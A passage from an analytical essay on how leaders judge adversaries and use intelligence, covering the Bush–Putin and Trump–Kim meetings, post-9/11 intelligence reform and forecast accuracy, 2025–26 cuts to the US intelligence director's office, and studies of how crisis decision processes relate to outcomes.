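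Most participants in these experiments judged strangers briefly and had little at stake, while leaders can talk for hours and compare one meeting with the next. But the other leader may be an unusually practised liar. There is also little reason to think that leaders are unusually good at detecting lies, since *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites evidence that people differ very little in how accurately they do so.

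*Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* (2024) describes another experiment, in which participants caught only 36% of the lies told to them. They gave too little weight to how surprising a statement was and too much to whether they had just lied themselves. Analysts who know an adversary's past statements and actions could help with the first mistake.

### Bush and Putin, Trump and Kim

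After meeting Vladimir Putin in Slovenia in June 2001, President George W. Bush said that he had looked Putin in the eye, found him trustworthy and got "a sense of his soul." Bush later recalled being moved by Putin's story of a cross from his mother that had survived a fire. William & Mary quotes Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, as saying that Bush had naively trusted Putin and been betrayed. In her memoir, however, Rice described this as a perception that the administration could never escape, not as her own verdict.

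Bush's impression was not obviously wrong at first. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Putin offered help and accepted American bases in Central Asia. But Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which surprised European leaders who had trusted Putin not to invade. Putin may have deceived Bush in 2001, or his aims may have changed later. Even an accurate impression of a leader can be out of date within a few years.

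The day after meeting Kim Jong Un in Singapore in June 2018, Donald Trump wrote that there was "no longer a Nuclear Threat from North Korea." In January 2019 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, gave the Senate a formal assessment that North Korea was unlikely to give up all its nuclear weapons, because its leaders saw them as critical to the regime's survival. Talks in Hanoi failed the following month, and in 2022 North Korea adopted a law declaring its nuclear status irreversible.

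Coats was right, but the meeting may still have been useful. Trump and Kim had threatened each other with war in 2017, and Holmes was optimistic about the summit because it gave each government a chance to learn what the other feared. A leader can gain from talking to an adversary without relying on his own impression of that person's honesty.

### Advice from outside the room

A leader has more reason to trust his impression over an estimate when the estimate relies on evidence that would look much the same whatever the adversary intended. In 1988, for example, the Soviet Union would have had thousands of tanks in Eastern Europe whether Gorbachev planned to use them or withdraw them. An impression is also more credible when it goes against what the leader expected or wanted to believe. By that test, Reagan's trust in Gorbachev was more credible than Chamberlain's trust in Hitler, because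 Reagan had distrusted the Soviet Union for decades and Chamberlain badly wanted Hitler to be honest.

The consequences of misjudging an adversary also matter. The 1987 missile treaty allowed inspections, so Reagan had a good chance of discovering Soviet cheating in time to respond. Germany gained Czechoslovakia's border fortifications along with the Sudetenland, and Chamberlain had no way to get them back when Hitler broke his word.

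Advisers who cannot attend a meeting can still help a leader test his impression of an adversary. Beforehand, they can suggest requests that a sincere adversary would probably grant and a deceiver would probably refuse. They can also ask the leader to write down what he would expect to see in the next six months if the adversary were lying. Afterwards, they can compare what the adversary said with his past statements and actions, but they need an exact record to do this, not just the leader's report that the talks went well.

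Someone who knows the adversary can also help, as Llewellyn Thompson did in 1962 with his knowledge of Khrushchev. But Henderson knew the Nazi leaders personally and was badly wrong about them. Alexander Cadogan, who succeeded Vansittart at the Foreign Office, thought Henderson's German friends had "completely bewitched" him.

In *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Mastro (2025) uses Yarhi-Milo's findings to argue that leaders can misjudge an adversary even when the intelligence is accurate and the bureaucracy works well. Leaders and analysts may look at the same evidence and disagree about which parts matter, so bringing them together more often may not be enough to prevent such misjudgments.

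Leaders may also not ask for help. In an experiment reported in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), people judging statements without help were right 46% of the time, no better than chance, while an algorithm was right 67% of the time. Only 31% of participants offered the algorithm's prediction asked to see it. When it predicted a lie, those who had asked made an accusation 85% of the time.

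## United States intelligence reform after 9/11 and Iraq, and its record

If formal intelligence assessments are often wrong, a president has some excuse for trusting his own impressions instead. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons a year later, the United States reorganised its intelligence agencies and set common standards for their analysis. Two decades later, there is some evidence of whether the changes made the analysis more accurate and of what presidents did with it.

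### The warnings of 2001

The bipartisan 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that the government had received many warnings about al-Qaeda in the summer before the attacks. CIA director George Tenet told the commission that "the system was blinking red." Most of the warnings pointed to attacks abroad. On 6 August, President Bush received a briefing article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US." It mentioned activity that might be preparation for hijackings but gave no date or specific plot.

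Officials in different offices had more specific evidence, but nobody connected it. In early 2000 the CIA learned that one al-Qaeda member, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had an American visa and that another, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not get them onto a watchlist until late August 2001, and the FBI was still looking for them when they boarded one of the planes. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix had suggested checking flight schools for followers of Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader. In August agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had little flying experience but was paying to train on a jumbo-jet simulator.

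Bush could not have acted on a plot that his agencies had not pieced together, so better intelligence work might have prevented this failure. The commission also faulted Bush and his predecessor, Bill Clinton, for not treating al-Qaeda as a more urgent threat.

### A new director and new standards

In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The law created a director of national intelligence to coordinate the agencies and replace the head of the CIA as the president's main intelligence adviser. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) traces the idea for this post to the 9/11 Commission. The errors over Iraq added to the pressure for reform and were a large part of why the law also required analytic standards and an ombudsman to protect the integrity of the analysis.

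The director of national intelligence took charge of the president's daily brief, the National Intelligence Council and the new National Counterterrorism Center, where analysts could see threat reports from across the government. But the director runs no spies, and the Pentagon and other departments kept control of most of the intelligence agencies. Dennis Blair, the third director, tried to take from the CIA the final say over who would be the senior American intelligence officer in each foreign country. He lost, and in Curlee and Feinberg's view the office lost much of its standing as a result.

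The director's office issued the analytic standards in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, explain their uncertainty and consider alternative explanations. The current version also defines probability words, so that "likely" means 55–80% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. Confidence is separate from probability, so an analyst can judge an event likely but have low confidence in that judgment because the evidence is thin. If analysts had followed these rules in 2002, they would have had to tell readers that nearly all their information about Iraq's mobile laboratories came from one man.

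Curlee, a former CIA analyst, and Feinberg, a former FBI official, think the standards helped modestly, mostly by making it easier to compare the agencies' conclusions when they disagreed. They also point out that Sherman Kent set out much the same principles in a 1949 book.

Information sharing also remained imperfect. In November 2009 a Nigerian banker told the American embassy that he feared his son had joined extremists in Yemen. The National Counterterrorism Center had this report, and the government had separate intelligence that al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was preparing a Nigerian for an attack, but nobody connected the two. On Christmas Day the son boarded a flight to Detroit with explosives in his underwear, but the bomb failed to go off properly.

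### Studies of accuracy

Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), describes three earlier studies of the accuracy of official judgments, with different results. Nicholas Miller found that 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates were very overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found that 99 forecasts by American analysts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others, and poorly calibrated overall. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts of the Middle East were systematically underconfident, meaning events the analysts called likely happened even more often than they had predicted.

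Miller's finding is encouraging, but governments usually keep estimates secret for decades, so much of the improvement it shows probably came before 2004. None of the three studies set out to measure the effect of the reform. The Canadian result may be partly due to how the office worked. When Barnes ran it, he made his analysts put numbers on their forecasts, so the forecasts could be scored. According to Friedman, American agencies have traditionally resisted scoring forecasts, arguing that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

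Friedman's own, much larger study collected 63,130 judgments between 2015 and 2023 from 1,894 military and civilian officials, who came from more than forty countries and took surveys at four military colleges. In one question, officials estimated the chance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

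Friedman used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if false), so lower is better. An official who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false. If 58% of the statements rated 90% are true, the official averages about 0.35 on them. Saying 58% every time would average about 0.24, and saying 50% would score exactly 0.25. Over all the questions, the average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials would have done better by answering 50% to everything. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped.

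They were also too ready to believe whichever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some officials to estimate the chance that Boko Haram, a Nigerian armed group, had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 questions of this type, the two average answers added up to 110%. Friedman thinks people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. He therefore suggests that analysts weigh several explanations at once, such as whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges, rockets or something else.

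A little training made officials' estimates more accurate. Before one set of surveys, 689 officials were chosen at random to spend about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. They averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 who had not (lower is better), and nearly all of the gain came from stating less certainty. That is a good result for two minutes of training, but the trained officials still did worse than someone who always answers 50%. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

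These were quick answers, mostly to factual questions and mostly from military officers. They are weak evidence about a National Intelligence Estimate, which several agencies argue over for weeks or months. They may be better evidence about the meetings where leaders decide, because a minister or general who says "90%" there has often not done any formal analysis. A leader who requires at least a 75% chance of success would attack at 90% but not at 58%.

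### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In 2005 the American agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In 2007, after receiving new intelligence, they concluded with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They had only moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007. The government published the 2007 judgments that December.

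In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush wrote that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side". He did not see how he could explain bombing the nuclear facilities of a country that his own agencies believed had no active weapons programme. He also wondered whether the analysts had been so anxious not to repeat their mistake over Iraq that they had underestimated Iran.

In a footnote, the analysts had defined the weapons programme as weapon design and secret work on uranium. This left out Iran's open uranium enrichment, even though enrichment is usually the hardest part of making a bomb. Officials who followed the subject knew this, but many newspaper readers would have learned only that Iran had stopped. The finding has held up well. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and only scattered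 activities afterwards. The complaint that the agencies reached their conclusion only by changing a definition therefore goes too far.

It is less certain that the estimate prevented a war. Bush was already fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he might not have ordered an attack on Iran anyway. But he had reacted similarly earlier in 2007, when Israel asked him to bomb a reactor Syria was secretly building. The CIA had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because analysts could not find the other facilities it would need. By his own account, Bush told Israel's prime minister that he could not justify an attack unless his agencies called it a weapons programme. Israel carried out the bombing itself that September.

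In both cases, analysts' careful statements about confidence seem to have restrained Bush, though more by making an attack hard to defend than by changing his view of the danger. They had this effect because he had already fought one war over weapons that did not exist. Trump cared much less about such statements. When the agencies publicly made a similar judgment about Iran in 2025, he said they were wrong and bombed the country.

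### The odds on bin Laden

By early 2011 CIA analysts thought bin Laden might be living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but they had no picture of his face. President Obama reportedly heard estimates of the chance that he was there ranging from about 30% to 95%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, put it at 60% and told Obama that the circumstantial case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had been stronger than this one. He thought the estimates differed because of the officers' experience. Those who had spent recent years catching terrorists were confident, and those who had worked on Iraq were not. In keeping with the new emphasis on alternative explanations, the National Counterterrorism Center had a separate team review the evidence, and it was more doubtful than most of the CIA.

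Obama later complained that the probabilities had "disguised uncertainty" and said he had treated the question as roughly a coin toss. It would have been more useful to know which evidence the people who estimated 40% and those who estimated 95% interpreted differently. However, the disagreement may not have mattered much. Suppose Obama valued a raid that found bin Laden at 10, a raid on the wrong house at −4, and no raid at 0. A raid would then have been worthwhile at any probability above about 29%, which was below every estimate he heard. If he had valued a raid on the wrong house at −15, the threshold would have been 60%, and his decision would have depended on whom he believed.

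Obama ordered the raid over the objections of his vice president, Joe Biden, and American commandos killed bin Laden on 2 May. Bin Laden's presence does not prove that 95% was the right estimate, since an event with a 50% chance happens half the time. The uncertainty affected how Obama attacked, because bombing the compound might have left no proof of who had been inside. Bombing would also have killed people nearby. But the raid sent troops into nuclear-armed Pakistan without its permission. Good intelligence helped Obama get what he wanted, but it is hard to call the decision safer for everybody else.

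### Whether the reform missed the cause

Paul Pillar argued in *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2011) that the intelligence agencies were the wrong target for Congress's reforms, because the CIA had been warning about al-Qaeda for years and the estimate on Iraq had not caused the war. In his view, politicians found it easier to blame and rearrange the agencies than to examine their own policies.

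Richard Betts was nearly as sceptical. "What can be improved easily helps marginally," he wrote, while larger improvements are hard to make. He held that leaders ignore intelligence more often than they misuse it, and Gregory Treverton, who had helped run the National Intelligence Council, agreed in his review of Betts's book *Enemies of Intelligence* for The American Interest. Betts also noted that the two failures called for different remedies. Bringing information together under one authority would help analysts find the kind of connections they missed before 9/11, but keeping rival agencies would guard against the too-ready agreement on thin evidence that occurred over Iraq. Stephen Marrin similarly concludes in *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023) that better intelligence will not necessarily produce better outcomes unless analysts work much more closely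 with policymakers.

Senator Susan Collins, who co-wrote the law, has defended it as a response to the 9/11 Commission's findings. She has a good case on information sharing, because the FBI would not have learned in 2000 that two al-Qaeda members were in California through any change of policy. The office has also done "unsexy, important things", according to a defence of it reported by KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. One example is common security rules for classified rooms, which let people from different agencies work in the same place.

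Pillar is more convincing about Iraq. Under the new standards, analysts would have written a more honest estimate, but Bush did not read all of the one he was given. His later caution over Iran and Syria suggests that the standards can matter when a president has to justify his decisions to a sceptical public, and Congress could not create that pressure by law.

### Dismissals and cuts in 2025 and 2026

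In the spring of 2025, the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. This judgment undercut the Trump administration's legal case for deporting alleged members. According to Curlee and Feinberg, Joe Kent, chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the assessment. The chair refused, and Gabbard removed him. Her office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence. That August, she also revoked 37 officers' security clearances.

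Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, the head of the National Security Agency, in April 2025 without giving a public reason. In August his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed General Jeffrey Kruse, who ran the Defense Intelligence Agency. Weeks earlier, a leaked preliminary assessment by Kruse's agency had found that the June strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only months, while Trump was saying they had obliterated it. The timing suggests a connection, but Hegseth was removing other senior officers too, and officials cited only a loss of confidence in Kruse.

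Gabbard also began shrinking the director's own office, which went from about 2,000 staff in January 2025 to about 1,300 when she left in June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). Trump then made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence experience, acting director and told him to start cutting. By late July the office was little more than half its January 2025 size. Many of those who left were officers on loan who returned to their own agencies, and the cuts had largely spared the counterterrorism centre. But the National Intelligence Council had lost about 20 people, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe.

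The administration gave several reasons for cutting the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Gabbard's spokeswoman said her cuts had saved nearly $1 billion, according to the Miami Herald. Pulte said he was removing redundant staff and "re-focusing ODNI on national security, the law, and the statute", according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. Trump has long believed that intelligence officers worked against him in his first term. Many Republicans in Congress and some former intelligence officials think the office grew far beyond what lawmakers intended in 2004.

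Even the critics partly accept the argument about size. Warner and Himes (2026), the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, wrote to Pulte that there was room for "responsible reductions", but that an acting director with no experience should not make them, especially without consulting Congress. The case for gutting the council is much weaker, because the council is small, does work that no single agency can do alone, and is part of the statute that Pulte said he was returning to. O'Neill (2026), in *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*, argues that the office's purpose may now be to serve the president politically rather than to advise him.

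Dismissing analysts for unwelcome judgments makes the remaining reports less informative, because the analysts who stay may be afraid to write what they believe. Gabbard's warning about the Strait of Hormuz would similarly have told Trump little if he thought she would give it whatever the evidence showed. Trump reportedly had an accurate forecast from the council before he attacked Iran in 2026, and attacked anyway. But even if Pillar is right that presidents mostly ignore estimates, a later president who wanted an honest answer would have difficulty getting one until analysts believed it was safe to give it.

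Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor, became director in August 2026 after the Senate confirmed him 51 to 47. He wants to return the office to its traditional work of coordinating the agencies, according to a late-October New York Times report relayed by Palmer (2026) in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*. He has disbanded a team that Gabbard set up to declassify old files, and stopped a plan to turn the office of the official who runs the president's daily brief into a private dining room. In October he took over the White House's AI portfolio, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

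Replacing the council's specialists on Russia and China will take years. Clayton also inherits a feud with the CIA that began under Gabbard and has disrupted joint analysis, which Congress created his post to improve. One American official told KRDO that the office would face "a very challenging rebuild" after Trump, if it survives in its current form.

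## What the record hides, and what can be counted

Officials and scholars who argue about whether presidents listen to intelligence mostly cite the same few events, such as Pearl Harbor, Vietnam, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Iraq. These events are famous because they ended badly, so they are poor evidence of how often leaders ignore good advice or how much harm that does.

### How cases enter the record

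Intelligence services keep many of their successes secret, because an enemy who learns how a service discovered his plans will hide the next ones better. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) quotes the former CIA analyst Paul Pillar on "the intelligence officer's curse" of having to hide most successes while failures become public. Secrecy makes advisers look less accurate than they are. It also makes leaders look less attentive, because a success usually requires someone to act on a correct report. Governments announce some successes, but outsiders can seldom check them. In October 2005 the White House published a list of ten serious al-Qaeda plots that it said had failed, and five years later Dahl could find out little about several of them.

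A warning can also prevent the event that would have proved it right, which makes ignoring warnings look safer than it is. Suppose analysts warn of an attack 20 times and are right about the enemy's plans 10 times. Leaders raise the alert every time, and the enemy calls off 8 of the 10 planned attacks because it has lost the advantage of surprise. Only 2 attacks follow the 20 warnings, so the analysts seem to be right 10% of the time instead of 50%, and the leaders seem to have reacted to 18 false alarms. Israel's costly preparations in the spring of 1973 looked like a false alarm. They would have looked the same to most Israelis if Sadat had meant to attack then and the preparations had deterred him.

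Disasters lead to inquiries, and investigators who can demand secret files will nearly always find somebody who was right. After a crisis that ends quietly, hardly anyone checks whether the leader followed his advisers. Inquiries therefore make leaders look more stubborn than they are. As a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center points out, hindsight also shows which opportunities officials missed, but not whether taking them would have prevented an attack.

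People forget most of the warnings that leaders ignored without any harm. Bush had this in mind when he said that officials had warned him about many things in Iraq, only some of which happened. General LeMay's prediction that a blockade of Cuba would lead straight to war is well known mainly because Kennedy was recording the meeting. As a result, advisers look more accurate than they are, and ignoring them looks more dangerous than it is.

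Secrecy lowers analysts' reputation and forgetting raises it, so famous cases cannot show whether analysts deserve a better one. But leaders probably listen more often than those cases suggest, because most people look for ignored advice only after a disaster.

### A hundred crises

Suppose we had complete records of 100 crises in which leaders received advice. The figures are made up.

| What the leader did | Crises | Disasters | Disaster rate |
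|---|---|---|---|
| Heeded the advice | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Ignored the advice | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 10% |

Leaders heeded advice 80% of the time, and disaster was six times as likely when they did not. A historian who studies only the 10 disasters will find that the leader had ignored advice in 6 of them, or 60%, and may conclude that leaders usually ignore advice and that there is little point in improving it. He needs to know how often disaster followed when leaders ignored advice, which he cannot work out from the disasters alone.

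He could correct his mistake by comparing the disasters with a sample of the 90 crises that ended quietly, as medical researchers compare patients who have a rare disease with a sample of healthy people. Leaders heeded advice in 76 of the 90 quiet crises, or 84%, but in only 40% of the disasters, so files on about 25 quiet crises would probably be enough to reveal the difference. But the sample has to be random, and it won't be if the government releases only the files it likes.

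Even complete records would not prove that heeding advice prevents disasters, because leaders who listen may differ from those who don't. In the next table, advice makes no difference. Cautious leaders never have a disaster, and reckless leaders have one in 40% of their crises whether or not they listen.

| Type of leader | Heeded advice | Disasters | Ignored advice | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
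| Cautious | 70 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Reckless | 10 | 4 | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 80 | 4 | 20 | 6 |

The totals are the same as before, so the gap between 5% and 30% appears even though the advice is useless. It appears because cautious leaders listen more. The gap can also understate how much advice helps if leaders listen mainly when the danger is obvious, because they then heed advice in the worst crises.

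The example also assumes that the advice was good. Kennedy was probably right to reject the Joint Chiefs' advice to bomb Cuba, and the hopeful estimate of 1963 misled the officials in Washington who believed it. A fair count would have to separate good advice from bad without judging it by the outcome.

### The plots that failed

Erik Dahl tried to count some of the successes missing from the record. He used press reports, court records and government statements to list 176 terrorist plots against Americans that failed between 1987 and October 2010, leaving out attacks in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 15 cases the terrorists tried to attack but killed none of their targets and did no serious damage. In 9 they gave up on their own, and in 24 Dahl could not establish why the plot had failed. Police, intelligence officers or other outsiders stopped the remaining 128.

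Of those 128 plots, 89 were domestic, meaning the plotters were mainly based in the United States or had chosen targets there. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 66 of the 89. Intercepted communications helped in 11 cases and the interrogation of detainees in 7. Another 8 failed partly because the plotters happened to meet an alert officer, for instance at a border crossing.

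One case began in January 2006, when a group of men took a video to an electronics shop in New Jersey to have it copied. An employee saw that it showed men firing what he thought were automatic rifles. He talked to his family, and the next day he told his managers and called the police. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months, until two of the men tried to buy machine guns. A court convicted five members of the group of conspiring to kill soldiers at the Fort Dix army base.

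Dahl concludes that officials usually stop a plot because somebody tells them about a specific plan, and seldom because a brilliant analyst connects scattered clues. He therefore thinks the usual lesson of 9/11 is wrong. His findings are good evidence about how plots fail, but they do not show that connecting clues is useless. He left out the attacks that succeeded, where failures to connect clues are more likely to show up.

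Dahl admits this weakness. If informants had also been present in three-quarters of the successful attacks, their presence in three-quarters of the foiled ones would not show that informants help stop attacks. Secrecy also distorts his figures on how plots were foiled, because a trial usually reveals an informant, while an agency can hide an intercepted call for decades. Some of the plots may never have been serious. Dahl cites a Syracuse University research group, which found that only about one in five American cases against people identified as international terrorists in the five years after 9/11 ended in a conviction. Defence lawyers often argue that the informant led the plotters on.

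Later work includes attacks that were prevented. Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, compares the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa and the attacks of 2001 with a planned attack on New York in 1993 that the authorities stopped. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* describes a larger project that compares plots that failed with attacks that went ahead, covering 121 plots in the United States and 314 in allied countries between 1993 and 2017. That comparison can show whether informants were more common in the foiled plots.

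Foiled plots are evidence of how well agencies collect information, but even a perfect list of them would show little about how presidents respond to unwelcome advice. An FBI supervisor who hears that someone is buying machine guns has every reason to act, and an arrest carries little risk for the country. Acting on a warning that a war will go badly may require a president to abandon something he wants.

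### Rating how presidents decide

Other researchers have counted decisions by presidents and prime ministers. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, studied 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1945 and 1975. They looked for seven faults that Janis had described in earlier work with the psychologist Leon Mann:

- considering too few options
- considering too few aims
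- neglecting the risks of the favoured option
- searching poorly for information
- interpreting information with a bias
- failing to reconsider options already rejected
- making no detailed plans for carrying out the decision or for things going wrong

Outside experts rated how each crisis affected vital American interests and the level of international conflict. Crises in which the president's decision-making had many of the faults tended to end worse for the United States and were more likely to increase conflict. This is some of the most direct evidence that careful decisions are safer, because the conflict rating comes close to measuring safety for everyone involved.

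But nineteen cases can give only a rough estimate. If a study of that size finds a correlation of 0.6 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

Hindsight may be a bigger problem. Researchers have to identify a decision's faults from histories and memoirs whose writers knew how the crisis had ended. Suppose every president's decision really had four of the seven faults, but historians search harder after a failure, so they find all four after failures and only two after successes. Decisions with more recorded faults will then have worse outcomes, even though the process made no difference. Using separate experts to rate the outcomes doesn't remove this bias, because it is already in the histories.

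Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, checked the best-documented of the 19 cases, the Cuban missile crisis. He found that the study's sources looked incomplete in light of new evidence, and he questioned its conclusions and its standards for a good process. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

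The secret trade over Turkey shows why both the sources and the standards matter. Anyone who relied on the official story would have thought Kennedy settled the crisis with his full group of advisers. A scorer who knew about the trade might mark him down for leaving most of them out, or give him credit for reconsidering an option the others had rejected.

One disputed case out of 19 would not overturn the result. But if the best-documented case had gaps, the other 18 probably have more. Random errors would make the link between process and outcome look weaker than it is, while errors due to hindsight would make it look stronger. Nobody knows which kind is more common in these cases.

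Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, tested the link between process and outcome in 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993. They used case studies to score the situation (including stress and shortage of time), the structure of the group, and how it handled information. Twenty-one foreign policy experts rated the decisions' effects on national interests and on international conflict. The group's structure and its handling of information were significantly related to the outcomes. The situation had very little effect on the outcomes or on how well the group handled information.

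The last finding counts against the idea, which some scholars have applied to July 1914, that stress and haste explain most bad decisions. A leader with a well-run group can apparently cope with a short deadline. But written case studies measure stress poorly, which makes any effect harder to detect, and few of the decisions can have involved as much pressure as the last week of July 1914.

Schafer and Crichlow's later book, *Groupthink versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (2010), covers 39 decisions. Going from 31 cases to 39 narrows the margin of error by only about a tenth, and hindsight affects the new cases as much as the old ones. The two teams' agreement is mildly reassuring because they mostly studied different years, but it would be more reassuring if someone had scored the decisions from documents written before the outcome was known.

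### Judging forecasts instead of outcomes

In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, Friedman and Zeckhauser doubt that studies of this kind can ever show objectively which procedures are best. To rate a crisis as good or bad for the national interest, an expert has to decide how much lives, money and reputation are worth, and reasonable people disagree about that. They propose a narrower test, "relative foresight", which measures whether a leader predicted the results of his choices better than colleagues who had similar information.

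By this test, President Obama did poorly on the bin Laden raid, because the estimates he heard averaged 69% and he treated the odds as even. He did better on Afghanistan. In December 2009 he announced that he was sending another 30,000 troops, though he doubted that they would stabilise the country. Most of his senior advisers supported the plan. The troops recaptured a good deal of territory but failed to contain the Taliban insurgency.

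Friedman and Zeckhauser acknowledge that one or two forecasts cannot show that someone is a good judge. But the Afghan case does show that better foresight does not always keep a leader from sending more troops. Obama had a more accurate view than his generals and still approved most of what they wanted, much as Johnson escalated in Vietnam despite serious doubts.

### Why some leaders get worse information

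The political scientist Tyler Jost, who thinks Johnson cut himself off from his officials, compares far more countries in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024). He calculates that since the Second World War states have missed their goals in more than half of the international crises they started. He thinks the cause is often that someone had the relevant information but it never reached the leader, or reached him unchecked.

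Jost's data cover 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. He classifies governments by how easily diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers can get information to the leader, and by whether they can see and challenge each other's information. Mastro notes that Jost's scheme has a fourth type, the "dictatorial", which is too rare to matter much.

| Type | How information moves | What tends to go wrong | Example |
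|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Officials inform the leader and check each other's reports | Least | India in 2001–02 |
| Siloed | Each ministry reports to the leader but cannot check the others | Errors go unchallenged | Pakistan in 1999 |
| Fragmented | The leader decides largely without officials | Known facts never arrive, and officials stop looking for more | China in 1969 |

States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely than the other two types to start crises in which they failed to reach their main goals. Jost found this pattern in both democracies and dictatorships, so although voters can punish a leader for a failed war, elections are not enough to give him good information beforehand.

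Jost also compares decisions made by the same leader. In the spring of 1962, Mao Zedong learned that Chiang Kai-shek, the ruler of Taiwan, was preparing to invade mainland China. As Jost explains in his interview with ChinaTalk, Mao consulted his generals and his diplomats. The diplomats suspected the United States was not behind the plan and asked American officials through an embassy channel in Warsaw. Kennedy personally approved a reassuring answer. Mao mobilised troops publicly but did not attack.

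By 1969 Mao had wrecked his foreign ministry in the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against officials he considered disloyal. That March he had Chinese troops ambush Soviet forces on the border, expecting Moscow to back down. Chinese diplomats had privately doubted that the Soviet threat was so serious, and the Soviet records that Jost has seen contain no sign of a planned Soviet attack. Moscow escalated in response, and by autumn it was making veiled nuclear threats.

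The comparison is persuasive about what Mao knew, but the two crises also differed in other ways. In 1962 China was suffering from a famine that his policies had caused, which gave him a good reason to avoid war. Mao also started the 1969 crisis himself, whereas Taiwan started the one in 1962.

Jost argues that leaders choose poor information because good information comes with a political risk. Officials who know enough to correct a leader can also oppose him in public, turn his colleagues against him or, in some countries, overthrow him. A leader who does not fear his officials will let them compete to inform him. If he fears them but also faces serious threats abroad, he tends to keep them in silos. If he fears them and cares mainly about domestic politics, he tends to shut them out. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 have switched from one of these arrangements to another, most of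 them years after taking office.

Shutting officials out also changes what they write. They try to find out what the leader believes and confirm it, or they make their reports so bland that nobody can blame them later. Jost thinks people enjoy agreeable news too much to discount it as a rational leader would, so frightened officials can leave a leader more confident than he would have been with no reports.

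Mastro objects that the theory makes officials sound better informed than they are. They too have incomplete information, and different ministries can interpret it differently. This especially weakens the case studies, which are meant to show that someone in the government already had information that might have prevented the mistake, because in a large government someone nearly always does. India's defence advisers were right in 1961 to fear that China would not let India hold its new border posts, but a leader has to decide which fears to believe before knowing which are right.

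In August 2025, Mastro wrote that President Trump seemed to be creating fragmented institutions, which might lead to miscalculation. Trump's attack on Iran six months later seems to fit that theory, but by most accounts he heard the main warnings from his intelligence chiefs before he decided. Poor channels to the president may still have made those warnings easier to dismiss.

### Reaching a goal is not the same as safety

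Jost's main result concerns whether states get what they want, which they can sometimes do by harming their neighbours. Suppose a government with poor information starts 10 crises and fails in 6 of them. It then improves its institutions, and its leaders can foresee 4 of those failures. They could stay out of those 4 crises, or replace them with 4 others that they expect to win.

| | Crises started | Goals missed | Goals reached |
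|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Leaders avoid the hopeless crises | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Leaders start winnable crises instead | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Failures fall from 6 to 2 in both cases, but in the first the neighbours face fewer crises, while in the second they face as many as before and lose more of them. A fall in failures is therefore consistent with information making leaders either safer or bolder.

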